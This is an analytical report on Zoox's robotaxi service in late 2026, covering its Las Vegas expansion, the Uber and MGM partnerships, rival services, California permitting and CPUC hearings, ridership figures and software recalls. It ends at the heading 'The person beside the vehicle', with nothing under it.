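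To serve Harry Reid International Airport, Zoox needed authorisation from the Clark County Department of Aviation as well as its Nevada permit. The company spent several months testing and mapping around the airport to meet the department's requirements, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. When the airport service opened on 3 September, no other autonomous vehicle company had that authorisation.

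It is unclear whether Zoox pays a fee or faces a limit on its vehicles at the terminals, as neither appeared in the launch coverage. James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, said the service would help the airport understand how robotaxis can work alongside its other transport.

Chrisley also called it "a first for this technology in an airport environment". "This technology" can only mean vehicles built without a driver's controls, because Waymo was already operating at airports including Phoenix and San Francisco, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*.

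Passengers have to use set pickup and drop-off points:

- **Terminal 1:** drop-off on the departures level, and pickup on Level 0, below baggage claim
- **Terminal 3:** drop-off and pickup on Level 0, outside baggage claim

A departing passenger therefore gets out beside the check-in area at Terminal 1 but has to take their bags upstairs at Terminal 3. The airport put up signs to the pickup points, according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers at Harry Reid*, and the Zoox app gives directions.

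The vehicles went from the airport to several resorts on the Strip, the Las Vegas Convention Center and the Sphere. These destinations were enough for many visitors, but they didn't help residents going home or people staying with friends in the suburbs.

Luggage space is also limited. Bags go on the floor of the passenger compartment, and Fox Business reported that a full vehicle has room for roughly one piece per person. Four people with weekend bags should fit, but a family with several large suitcases may need a bigger car.

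KTNV saw dozens of people taking rides on the first day. That is a reasonable start for a small fleet, but those riders were a tiny share of the passengers at one of the country's busiest airports.

Zoox did not keep the airport to itself for long. Waymo had begun serving both terminals by 22 October, seven weeks later.

### Downtown and the Arts District, 12 November

On 12 November Zoox announced that its service now covered Downtown Las Vegas (the city's older casino centre) and the nearby Arts District. Focal News' *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) described this as the first expansion beyond the resort corridor. The earlier stops at AREA15 and the airport were already slightly off the Strip, but Downtown is a few miles north of most earlier stops and has more residents.

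The streets are also different, with pedestrians, cyclists and delivery trucks sharing tight road space in these districts, according to Focal News. The vehicles must track more road users than on a wide boulevard, but they can usually drive more slowly, and the federal speed limits restrict them less than on trips to distant suburbs.

Downtown is in the city of Las Vegas, but the city cannot require its own permit. Zoox may have needed the Nevada Transportation Authority's agreement if Downtown was outside the area the agency had already approved.

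At the same time, the company extended its hours, running from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. The three-hour gap matters more in Las Vegas than in most cities. Someone who leaves a nightclub at 4 a.m. or has to be at the airport by 5:30 a.m. still needs another way to travel.

Zoox also began using an updated vehicle with a lighter interior in Las Vegas, presumably the refreshed version it had shown in June. The vehicle still depends on the federal exemption.

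#### Fixed stops or any address?

Riders probably still travel between fixed stops. In early September, Herger described trips between a few predetermined locations at a limited number of resorts. In November, Zoox announced coverage of whole districts, which could mean that passengers can now choose any address within them. But Zoox also said it planned to keep adding access to resorts and entertainment venues, which it would have little need to do one at a time if its vehicles could already stop anywhere.

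The difference matters more Downtown than on the Strip, because casino visitors can use the casino's pickup point, while a resident of the Arts District may live several streets from the nearest stop. If Zoox has kept fixed stops, the wider area is useful mainly to people going out for the evening.

### Uber starts assigning Zoox vehicles, 16 November

Uber customers could get a Zoox from Monday 16 November. Zoox and Uber (2026) had announced in March that they planned to start in Las Vegas during the summer, so the launch came roughly two months late. Nevada did not approve Uber's subsidiary Aviari until 20 August, which may explain some of the delay.

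#### Which rides qualify

A customer cannot ask Uber for a Zoox. According to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026), Uber may assign one to a customer who requests any of these ride types:

- UberX, the standard service
- Comfort
- Electric
- Comfort Electric
- Wait & Save, a cheaper option for people willing to wait longer

Customers can improve their chances of getting a robotaxi by turning on autonomous rides in the app's ride preferences, but the trip also has to be eligible. If Zoox still uses fixed stops, a request from a suburban house will bring a human driver regardless of the customer's settings.

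Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said a separate option for autonomous rides would come "as availability and reliability improve". Waiting is sensible because Zoox's own app often showed no vehicles available in September, and a robotaxi button that did the same would annoy Uber's customers. By mixing Zoox vehicles with ordinary cars, Uber can send a robotaxi when one is near and a human driver otherwise.

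Uber tells customers when it has matched them with a Motional robotaxi and lets them switch to a car with a driver. It probably does the same with Zoox, since both are in the same app.

#### How Uber sets the fare

Customers pay nothing extra when Uber matches them with a Zoox robotaxi, according to AiSeek's *Uber adds Zoox robotaxis to Las Vegas platform* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. This is not the best source for pricing, but the claim is plausible because Uber has the same arrangement with Motional.

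The customer therefore appears to pay Uber's price for the type of ride they requested, not the fare Zoox calculates for its own app. If Uber assigned a Zoox to an UberX customer at $20 for a trip like the $28 one that Las Vegas Then and Now described, that customer would pay $8 less for the same kind of vehicle, and a Wait & Save customer might pay even less.

Riders who want to be sure of getting a Zoox have to use Zoox's app and accept its price. Uber could be cheaper for those who would like a Zoox but would accept another car, although its prices can also rise sharply when demand is high. It is not clear whether Uber customers pay Zoox's destination fees, or whether Uber can assign a Zoox to an airport trip.

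When Bloomberg reported on the agreement in March, Zoox and Uber had not disclosed how they would share the revenue. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether Zoox earns more or less from an Uber trip than from one of its own. Zoox has to share the fare, but an Uber customer may fill a vehicle that would otherwise have been empty.

#### Maintenance and the Nevada permit

Uber does not handle maintenance or other services for Zoox in Las Vegas, although it does for other developers of autonomous vehicles. Zoox tends to do such work itself. Uber brings in customers, but Zoox still has to pay for charging, cleaning and repairs.

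The Uber trips probably come under Aviari's permit. Technopolis News does not name Aviari, but it describes a permit for up to 1,000 robotaxis in Clark County under Uber's partnerships with Zoox and Motional. The size and area match the approval the Nevada Department of Business and Industry announced for Aviari in August. Uber's role in arranging the rides also seems to require this kind of permit.

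Zoox's own permit, for up to 100 vehicles, should still cover the rides it sells through its app. The same vehicle could then work under one permit in the morning and the other in the afternoon. It is uncertain whether the vehicle would count towards both limits.

#### What each company gains

Uber was the first outside ride-hailing company Zoox had worked with. Through Uber's app, Zoox can reach people who already use Uber and would not install another app for a weekend in Las Vegas. Zoox has also kept its own app, so it can still deal directly with customers who prefer its vehicles.

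Uber gave up developing its own autonomous vehicle and instead works with more than 30 partners, including makers of delivery robots and drones. It plans to put more than $10 billion into such partnerships and hopes to offer customers more than 2,000 driverless taxis in 2027, according to AiSeek. It has good reason to want several suppliers, because its agreement with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta ends in January 2028 and Waymo is moving towards taking bookings through its own app.

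### Hotel pickup points and the MGM agreement

Uber and Zoox also became the rideshare and robotaxi partners for MGM Resorts International's Las Vegas properties under a multiyear agreement. The three companies will work on pickup and drop-off points and signs to help people find the robotaxis.

Signs matter at large resorts, which have several entrances with long indoor walks between them. Each resort has a designated place for ride-hailing cars and robotaxis, often well away from the main door. At the Aria, Herger had to go down to a basement level to meet the vehicle.

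Zoox vehicles have no driver to phone or wave to a lost passenger, so passengers have to identify their vehicle by its lights or, as Axios reported, by a sound they have chosen in the app. These signals help only once the passenger has found the pickup area. If the passenger is still looking for it in the casino, the vehicle has to wait, and a small fleet can't carry many people while its vehicles are waiting in basements.

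MGM is an especially useful partner for Zoox. Las Vegas Then and Now lists 15 stops besides the airport, and seven are at resorts MGM operates: Bellagio, Aria, New York-New York, MGM Grand, Excalibur, Luxor and Mandalay Bay. Better pickup points there would improve nearly half of the listed stops without changing the vehicle or its software.

Nothing in the announced terms suggests that MGM will keep other robotaxis out, but a partner with a convenient, well-marked space has an advantage over a competitor whose passengers have to walk further. On 13 August, Waymo (2026) announced a similar agreement to be the official autonomous ride-hailing partner of the Las Vegas Raiders football team and Allegiant Stadium, with its own pickup and drop-off area at the stadium.

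### Fleet size and the limits on growth

The size of Zoox's Las Vegas fleet at the end of 2026 is unknown. The company had about 50 vehicles on the Strip when it began charging fares, and it published no new figure with the airport service in September. In November it did not immediately say how many vehicles it would add for Downtown and the Arts District, and Uber described the fleets available through its app only as limited.

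This makes the expansion hard to judge. If Zoox has added many vehicles, passengers can reach more places and may wait no longer than before. If it still has about 50, those vehicles must cover the airport, the Strip and Downtown, and serve customers from two apps. The expansion could then make the service worse for someone at a busy hotel on a Saturday night.

Demand does not seem to have limited the number of rides, at least in September, given the shortages in the app. Khosrowshahi's remark about availability suggests that vehicles were still scarce in November. However, Waymo had entered the market by then, and some people who could not get a Zoox may have used Waymo instead.

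Zoox is much closer to Nevada's legal limit on its fleet than to the other legal limit, and would reach Nevada's by doubling its August fleet. Aviari's permit might let Zoox run more vehicles if those working for Uber do not count towards Zoox's own limit, but Zoox would have to share the permit's 1,000 places with Motional.

That leaves the supply of finished vehicles as the most likely constraint in the autumn, since the Hayward plant had been working far below its claimed capacity. The arrival of the updated version suggests that new vehicles were reaching Las Vegas, but it doesn't show how quickly. Zoox may also have chosen to expand slowly, since it was still learning to run a paid service and has to divide the same small fleet among all the cities it enters.

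Zoox advertises up to 16 hours on a single charge, and the service now runs 21 hours a day. A vehicle working from opening to closing would have to leave the road to recharge at least once, in addition to any time spent on cleaning or repairs.

The speed and weather rules mainly restrict where and when Zoox's robotaxis can drive, rather than how many it can use, so building more would not remove those restrictions.

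### Rival driverless services at the end of 2026

For five weeks, Zoox was the only company selling robotaxi rides to the public in Las Vegas. Waymo then opened its service there on 14 September with a few dozen vehicles, according to *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Its initial fleet was roughly the same size as Zoox's, but Waymo had far more vehicles to draw on, with about 4,000 across the country by mid-November.

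Most of Waymo's Las Vegas vehicles are Ojais, electric vehicles that Waymo builds on a platform from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. According to Waymo (2026), a new version with softer seats and a wireless phone charger was due to begin serving Las Vegas within weeks of 6 October, so any advantage Zoox had from its updated interior did not last long.

Waymo's more important advantage is the choice of destinations. McCarthy reported in October that passengers could ride between the airport and anywhere in a 24-square-mile service area. A Waymo customer does not have to check whether a hotel or restaurant is on a list of stops.

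It is unclear whether that area includes Downtown. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) described the launch area as running along the Strip as far north as Sahara Avenue, which is south of Downtown. McCarthy included Downtown five weeks later. Waymo may have expanded in between, or McCarthy may have used "Downtown" loosely.

Motional, majority-owned by Hyundai, took longer to remove its human operators. It began offering rides through Uber in March, when passengers could use designated places such as Resorts World and the Encore, as well as the kerbside Downtown and in the Town Square shopping district near the airport (Motional, 2026). Uber said at the time that an operator would initially monitor the road from behind the steering wheel.

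The fully driverless service began on 2 December, as *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) also reported. Uber can now send one of Motional's Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars to customers who request UberX, Electric, Comfort or Comfort Electric, at no extra cost. The service area includes casino pickup zones on the Strip, Downtown, and popular shopping and community districts, according to *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Focal News, 2026).

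Khosrowshahi had already called Las Vegas the first US city where customers could reach two fully driverless partners through Uber. This only became true sixteen days after Zoox joined the app, because Motional's cars still had people behind the wheel when Zoox joined.

Like Zoox, Motional is now an Uber partner, and the two companies compete for the same customers. Motional has driven more than a million miles autonomously in Las Vegas and has over 250 employees there. Unlike Zoox's, its cars have steering wheels, which makes them easier to move when they get stuck.

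| | Zoox | Waymo | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, fully driverless rides since | 10 August | 14 September | 2 December |
| Vehicle | Zoox robotaxi, with no steering wheel | Mostly the Ojai | Hyundai Ioniq 5 |
| How to book | Zoox app, or by chance through Uber | Waymo app | By chance through Uber |
| Airport service | Since 3 September | By 22 October | Not confirmed |
| Where passengers can go | Probably fixed stops on or near the Strip, Downtown and in the Arts District | Anywhere in a 24-square-mile area | Parts of the Strip, Downtown and some shopping and community districts |

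Tesla had Nevada's approval, but it is unclear whether the company had begun selling fully driverless rides in Las Vegas by early December.

Waymo probably had the more useful service by then for passengers who wanted to get across the city, because they could choose their destination. Zoox still had the most unusual vehicle, and the MGM agreement could make it easier to find at many of the hotels where Zoox's customers stay. But Zoox would still need enough vehicles to pick them up promptly.

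## Why Zoox needed more permits to charge in California

In December 2026, four months after Zoox began charging in Las Vegas, its rides in San Francisco were still free. The commercial exemption had removed the federal obstacle to fares, but California requires separate permits for testing a robotaxi service and for running one as a business. Zoox had only testing permits, and there is no public record that it had applied for the business ones.

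### Testing and deployment

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may drive on public roads. It issues permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means commercial use. A testing permit limits the payment a company can take from the public, as the California DMV (2021) explained when it issued deployment permits to the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise.

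An applicant for a deployment permit must describe its vehicles' operational design domain. The DMV must then be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of crashes, injuries or deaths, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a 14 August letter that sets out the current procedure.

The CPUC, which regulates the passenger service, has pilot programmes that allow only free rides and deployment programmes that allow fares. Each type has a version for vehicles with a safety driver and one for vehicles without. The Zoox robotaxi has no driver's seat, so Zoox needs the driverless version.

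A company must hold the DMV's deployment permit before it can charge for driverless rides. It must also insure its vehicles and give the CPUC a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how passengers will find the right vehicle, get in and out safely, and contact the company during a ride. It must also explain what the company will do if somebody outside the vehicle is hostile. These measures must work for passengers with disabilities too.

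The company submits all this in an application called an advice letter. Anyone may protest within 20 days. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, but CPUC staff can approve later changes, such as a larger service area.

The CPUC created the fare-charging programmes in 2020. The DMV adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). The rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles drive, when public safety requires it, Sierra Daily News reported.

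The new rules may also require extensive driving in California before a company can apply for deployment. The California DMV's draft *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) called for 100,000 test miles in the state within the intended operational design domain, and 50,000 miles there under the driverless testing permit. Up to 200,000 of the total test miles could come from elsewhere if the company supplied a summary of that testing, including crash reports. Zoox's driving in Las Vegas could therefore have counted toward the total, but could not have replaced testing in California. The final figures may differ.

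### The permits Zoox holds

Zoox has four permissions in California, two from each agency:

- The DMV lets it test with a safety driver on any public road in the state.
- The DMV also lets it test without a driver, but only in approved areas and conditions.
- The CPUC's drivered pilot lets it carry passengers free of charge with a safety driver.
- The CPUC's driverless pilot lets it carry them free of charge in the robotaxi.

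The DMV issued the driverless testing permit in September 2020, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020). It allowed the robotaxi itself onto public roads in 2023. In March 2025, the approved driverless area covered only Foster City and part of San Francisco's SoMa district, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*. The area must have grown since then, because the service now covers much of San Francisco.

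In 2018 Zoox became the first company to get a CPUC permit for passenger service in autonomous vehicles, the public broadcaster KQED reported at the time. The permit required a safety driver and barred fares. Zoox applied to join the driverless pilot on 19 July 2023, according to its letter to the commission (Zoox, 2025).

The CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025) now covers both pilots. Condition 12 states that the permit "does not authorize the acceptance of any monetary compensation" for rides in test vehicles. This is the condition that most directly prevents Zoox from charging in San Francisco, but removing it would not be enough because Zoox would still have only testing permits from the DMV.

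The CPUC permit expires on 21 December 2027, and Zoox can apply to renew it for another three years, so the company could keep giving free rides for a long time without moving to the next stage.

The permit also excuses Zoox from registering its robotaxis as commercial vehicles. They use manufacturer's plates, which California intends for limited testing and demonstration. For full deployment, Zoox would have to register them commercially, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that Commissioner Matthew Baker issued on 4 September.

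### How the federal exemption affects a California application

Without the commercial exemption, Zoox could not have used a California deployment permit to charge fares. The exemption also strengthens the argument Zoox made in its August 2025 letter to the CPUC, that California does not require an autonomous vehicle to have wipers, mirrors and similar equipment as long as the vehicle otherwise complies with federal regulations. Zoox was relying on the demonstration exemption then, and it now has one that covers commercial service.

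The DMV still has to consider how the vehicle drives, which the federal exemption did not settle. The agency could accept NHTSA's finding and still decide the robotaxi is not ready for San Francisco's steep streets and fog.

### No deployment application on record

A search of DMV and CPUC public records found no deployment application from Zoox, and therefore no protests or decision. The evidence is stronger for the CPUC, whose *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists every such application as of 25 February 2026, all from Cruise or Waymo. The list does not cover the months from then to December.

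Zoox's report to the CPUC for April to June 2026 was for the pilot programme, according to Platform Aeronaut, which tracks these filings. Tolomia reported after the federal exemption that Zoox still lacked deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. Zoox may have applied to the DMV since then, but the department's public list would not show a pending application because it includes only issued permits.

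The earlier cases suggest the CPUC stage might take seven or eight months. Cruise waited almost seven months, from 5 November 2021 to its approval on 2 June 2022, and Waymo waited almost eight after applying on 12 December 2022. If Zoox had its DMV permit and applied to the CPUC on 1 January 2027, it would get a decision between late July and the end of August at the same pace.

Levinson's plan for paid rides in the Bay Area during 2026 was therefore unrealistic by the summer, unless the CPUC acted much faster than it had for the other two companies. Zoox may have preferred to wait for the federal exemption before applying. That would be understandable, but running the two procedures one after the other delays the first paid ride.

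A company can expand its service area more easily before it starts charging fares. In the driverless pilot, it needs the DMV's approval to enlarge the area but only has to tell the CPUC within one business day. Once it charges fares, it has to submit a revised passenger safety plan for public comment and wait for CPUC staff to approve it. Waymo's three requests for this approval took about six weeks in 2024, eight weeks in 2025 and more than six months in 2026.

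### Arguments before the CPUC

Zoox has not filed a deployment application, so Californians have had none to protest. They have instead raised their complaints in response to Waymo's applications and in a rulemaking that the CPUC opened in August 2025 to revise its robotaxi rules. Most of the complaints are about Waymo, which has far more vehicles in the state, but the revised rules will also apply to Zoox.

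#### Blackouts and emergencies

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Some Waymo vehicles stopped in the road. At a hearing three weeks later, recorded in the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the vehicles had sent requests for remote staff to confirm it was safe to proceed, and so many arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo was changing its software to rely less on these confirmations.

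Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance called the blackout a possible "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake, when perhaps no company would have enough remote staff. This is a strong objection, because vehicles across the whole fleet would need more help at the same time. It also applies to Zoox, though its fleet is small and its vehicles are supposed to be able to pull over without a connection.

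Joseph Augusto, an Uber and Lyft driver, said he had been stuck behind a Waymo that froze in the middle of the road. Cindy Reyes, speaking for several locals of the Service Employees International Union and a gig workers' union, wanted clear standards for when companies would be investigated and penalized, with penalties including suspending a company's right to carry passengers. She also wanted local governments and the public to have a say before a suspended company could resume service.

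The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether the blackout had affected Zoox's vehicles. Zoox's lawyer, Molly Zimney, replied that the company had received the questions only three days earlier and would rather answer in writing. The short notice was a fair reason to defer the broader policy questions, but a less convincing reason to defer a simple factual one. Tesla's lawyer said at the hearing that Tesla's cars, which had drivers, had kept running.

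San Francisco's deputy city attorney, Misha Tsukerman, said the city was still collecting information about the effect on first responders. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency later argued that CPUC staff should be able to restore a suspended permit only if it was for a pilot with safety drivers and the suspension was unrelated to safety or to misleading customers or the commission.

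Zoox took a middle position, wanting staff to handle isolated incidents but accepting that the commissioners should decide when a deployed service had systemic problems. Baker's September proposal would let staff restore a permit once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown it had fixed the problem. Staff could refer difficult cases to the commissioners. The proposal is closer to what the companies wanted than to what the city and unions asked for.

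#### Vehicles without driver's controls

Zoox asked the CPUC not to require repeated renewals of its exemption from inspecting equipment that the robotaxi does not have. Under the existing rules, staff can exempt a pilot for 12 months and renew the exemption once. Baker's proposal would make the exemption unnecessary, because a company would have to inspect only equipment that its vehicle has or that the law requires. This seems sensible, because recording that a vehicle has no mirror does not make anyone safer.

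Zoox, Waymo and Volkswagen also opposed any extra requirement to tell passengers about vehicles without controls or get their consent. Baker's proposal would postpone larger policy questions about these vehicles because there is little evidence yet about their risks to passengers. A company adding a new type of vehicle would still have to update its passenger notice and, for a driverless service, its safety plan.

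Zoox argued that the CPUC didn't need to publish the operational design domains of pilot services because the DMV already reviewed them, but Baker sided with San Francisco's agencies and the taxi workers, who wanted more openness. The proposal would also let pilot services carry passengers to airports, as Zoox had asked, but would make the airports' written permission public, which Zoox had opposed.

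The CPUC could vote on the proposal on 8 October at the earliest. It was still adopting new rules at the end of that month, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. The search found no record of a final decision. None of the proposed changes would let Zoox charge a fare.

#### Jobs and access for disabled people

San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi advisory committee protested against Waymo's expansion in early 2026. They argued that robotaxis would take work from taxi drivers, and the transport agency feared that stopped vehicles would block its buses and trams. CPUC staff replied that the commission had already decided the policy questions and that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, so neither protest gave valid grounds for refusal.

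Opponents of a Zoox application would face the same problem. They would have a better chance if they showed an error or omission in the company's safety plan than if they argued that robotaxis harm taxi drivers. General objections belong in the rulemaking, but Baker's proposal would postpone the larger questions about vehicles like Zoox's, so those objections could go unanswered until after Zoox had applied.

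Disability groups have mostly supported robotaxis before the CPUC. LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the National Federation of the Blind of California were among 29 organisations and individuals who backed Waymo's 2026 expansion, which supporters said would make travel easier for disabled people. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that LightHouse also works with Zoox. This partnership is relevant context for LightHouse's view but does not make it wrong.

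Blind passengers and wheelchair users may need different things from a robotaxi. *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision*, a 2020 opinion article in Streetsblog SF, criticised the CPUC for not encouraging "universal design", which means designing vehicles from the start for people with all kinds of disabilities. The criticism is especially relevant to Zoox, which designed its own vehicle and so did not have to work around the doors and seats of an existing car.

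### What California's cities can do

California's cities cannot veto a robotaxi service. San Francisco challenged the CPUC's approvals of Waymo and Cruise in 2023, but Waymo's approval survived. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that drivers and local officials rallied outside the CPUC on 29 October 2026 to demand more local control, and that San Diego transport officials did the same in November.

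The arguments for and against local permits are much the same as in Nevada. California can act on traffic problems itself. In November, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). But a city has to persuade the state to act.

Cities have some narrower powers. They can regulate kerbs, for example by forbidding commercial vehicles to load passengers more than 18 inches (46 cm) from the kerb. Airports can refuse access. From 2028, a new state law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law will not punish shorter delays, many of which could be serious, for example at a fire.

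A city can also act against a company's depots. Santa Monica's council declared overnight work at two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance in November 2025, after neighbours complained about beeping and glare. Waymo sued, and the city countersued. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that a judge barred the overnight work in July 2026, but an appeal court put that order on hold in September.

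### California and Nevada compared

Nevada, like California, has one agency for vehicles and another for passenger service. Zoox could start charging for rides in Nevada by getting its existing passenger permit amended, but in California it needs new permission from both agencies.

| | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without a driver | DMV compliance certificate | DMV driverless testing permit |
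| Free public rides | Interim permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority | CPUC driverless pilot permit |
| Paid rides | Amended permit from the same authority | DMV deployment permit, then CPUC driverless deployment approval |
| Local control | No special local permit, but airports can set terms | No local veto, but airports must agree |
| Zoox in December 2026 | Charging fares | Free rides only |

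### San Francisco and Los Angeles

Zoox has kept expanding in San Francisco without charging fares. On 7 December 2026 Maxwell reported that it had added eight neighbourhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond, Bayview and the Haight, and now ran from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day. Only members of Zoox Explorers could ride in the enlarged area. The programme gives people from the waitlist free rides in return for feedback. Zoox gave no date for opening the service to everyone.

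Los Angeles is at an earlier stage. Zoox had tested there since spring 2025, and in November 2026 it began driving the robotaxi in Santa Monica, offering rides only to employees and their families and friends. It plans to open a waitlist in 2027 and then start an Explorers programme. Santa Monica's city manager, Oliver Chi, praised Zoox's "measured, collaborative approach". The city's recent dealings with Waymo have been less friendly.

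Zoox's plan for Los Angeles in 2027 does not include a date for paid service. Waymo got state approval to charge there in March 2024, about six weeks after asking the CPUC. But Waymo already had permission to charge in San Francisco and needed only staff approval for the new area. Zoox would first need its DMV deployment permit and a vote of the CPUC's commissioners.

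## Ridership and safety: what the figures show

Zoox carried nearly a million riders before it charged its first fare, according to the larger of two totals it gave that summer. It does not seem to have published a count of paying passengers since. Its safety record is also hard to reduce to one number, but its recall reports to NHTSA describe several of its vehicles' mistakes in detail.

### Riders, rides and miles

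At the end of July 2026, Zoox said that more than half a million people had ridden in its vehicles (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Less than a week later, Axios reported nearly 1 million riders. Zoox's 105 four-seat vehicles could not have carried that many additional riders in a few days. Either the lower figure was out of date, or it counted repeat riders only once. In the second case, each person would have averaged slightly under two trips, which is consistent with people taking free rides to a casino and back.

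The number of rides differs from the number of riders, because three friends travelling together count as three riders but one ride. Gioino mentions a total of 350,000 rides along the Strip but credits it only to "reporting", so its origin is unclear. An average of two people per ride would make that 700,000 riders in Las Vegas, leaving up to 300,000 for the other cities. The totals can therefore all be true, but Zoox has not said how many people usually share a vehicle.

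Gioino also attributes the nearly 1 million riders and more than 3 million miles of driving to Las Vegas alone, but Axios and Claims Journal give the same rider total for Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami combined.

The four-city version is more plausible. About 330 days passed between the opening of the free service and early August 2026. To drive 3 million miles in that time, the 50 or so vehicles on the Strip would each have needed to average about 180 miles a day, in city traffic and mostly on trips of a few miles. Across all 105 vehicles, the average would be less than 90 miles a day. The fleet was smaller for part of the year, so the real averages must have been higher, which makes the Las Vegas version even less plausible.

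Sources also disagree on a smaller point, which is when the 3 million miles began. Axios counts them from the opening of the free public service in September 2025, while Claims Journal gives them as the robotaxi's total to date. The total appears to leave out Zoox's converted test cars. New Mobility News' *Amazon's Zoox launches first robotaxi service in Las Vegas* credited the company with "millions of autonomous miles" when the free service opened, a figure that probably included the test cars.

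All the rides in these totals were free. Waymo, by comparison, was providing about 500,000 trips a week in August, so in two weeks it carried at least as many people as Zoox had in eleven months.

### Ridership since 10 August

A search found no count of rides or riders since Zoox began charging fares. On 15 November 2026, The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* repeated the company's August totals of over 3 million miles and nearly 1 million passengers in four cities.

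The figures were almost certainly out of date by then. Nearly 1 million riders in 330 days is about 3,000 a day. At that rate, Zoox would have carried another 290,000 between 10 August and 15 November. Fares may have put off some riders, but not all, and rides in San Francisco were still free.

Even an updated total would not show how the paid service was doing unless Zoox reported Las Vegas separately from its other cities. Zoox would also need to count the rides it sells through its own app separately from those Uber assigns, because Uber passengers may not have asked for a Zoox.

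### Five software recalls

Zoox filed five safety recalls between March 2025 and July 2026, all for its automated driving system (ADS) software. None required a trip to a workshop. Zoox owns every vehicle, so it could update the software across the fleet, and it finished each update before filing the recall.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Update finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Braking too hard near cyclists and motorcyclists | 258 | 7 November 2024 |
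| 1 May 2025 | Misjudging a car that edges out of a driveway | 270 | 17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | 270 | 21 May 2025 |
| 22 December 2025 | Crossing lane lines unnecessarily near junctions | 332 | 19 December 2025 |
| 16 July 2026 | Failing to detect heavy smoke | 105 | 15 July 2026 |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious a fault was, since every vehicle with the same software has the same fault. The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026) reports that the 2025 recalls covered both robotaxis and converted test cars, while the smoke recall covered only the robotaxis. The drop from 332 to 105 therefore does not mean that Zoox lost two thirds of its fleet.

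The list of recalls is probably complete up to July 2026. Zoox numbers its recalls, ending 2025 with 25-04 in December and starting 2026 with 26-01, the smoke recall. A search found no later recall.

#### Hard braking

On 24 April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test car in Las Vegas. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car's automated driving system (ADS) braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. Four days later in San Francisco, another motorcyclist was riding between lanes and came up quickly behind a second test car. The ADS wrongly expected a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had safety drivers.

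NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024 and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and that three of the collisions had caused an injury. NHTSA's closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), lists an injury for each of the three crashes that Zoox had to report under the agency's standing order on automated vehicles. The Las Vegas crash is one of them, so the motorcyclist was probably hurt.

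Zoox argued for months that neither kind of braking was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was small. It eventually filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". It also told the agency that the problem had never occurred on the driverless robotaxis and had not recurred on the test cars after April 2024.

Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the vehicle. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that it had injured test drivers at both Waymo and Zoox, and that some had needed months off work. Zoox passengers have seat belts but, unlike test drivers, cannot brake or steer.

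#### The car in the driveway

The next recall followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car. Nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives Zoox's account of the fault. When a car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph, the automated driving system could overestimate the likelihood that the car would keep coming and plan the robotaxi's path around that prediction. If the car then stopped, the robotaxi might not have time to change its path.

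Human drivers also have to guess what a car in a driveway will do, but a careful one slows down until the other driver's intention is clear. In its report, Zoox attributes the danger to the software's prediction and doesn't say whether the other driver was also at fault.

Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it resumed on slower roads, having concluded from simulation that the fault appeared only above 40 mph. It needed the new software before it could resume on the faster Las Vegas routes.

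#### The person beside the vehicle

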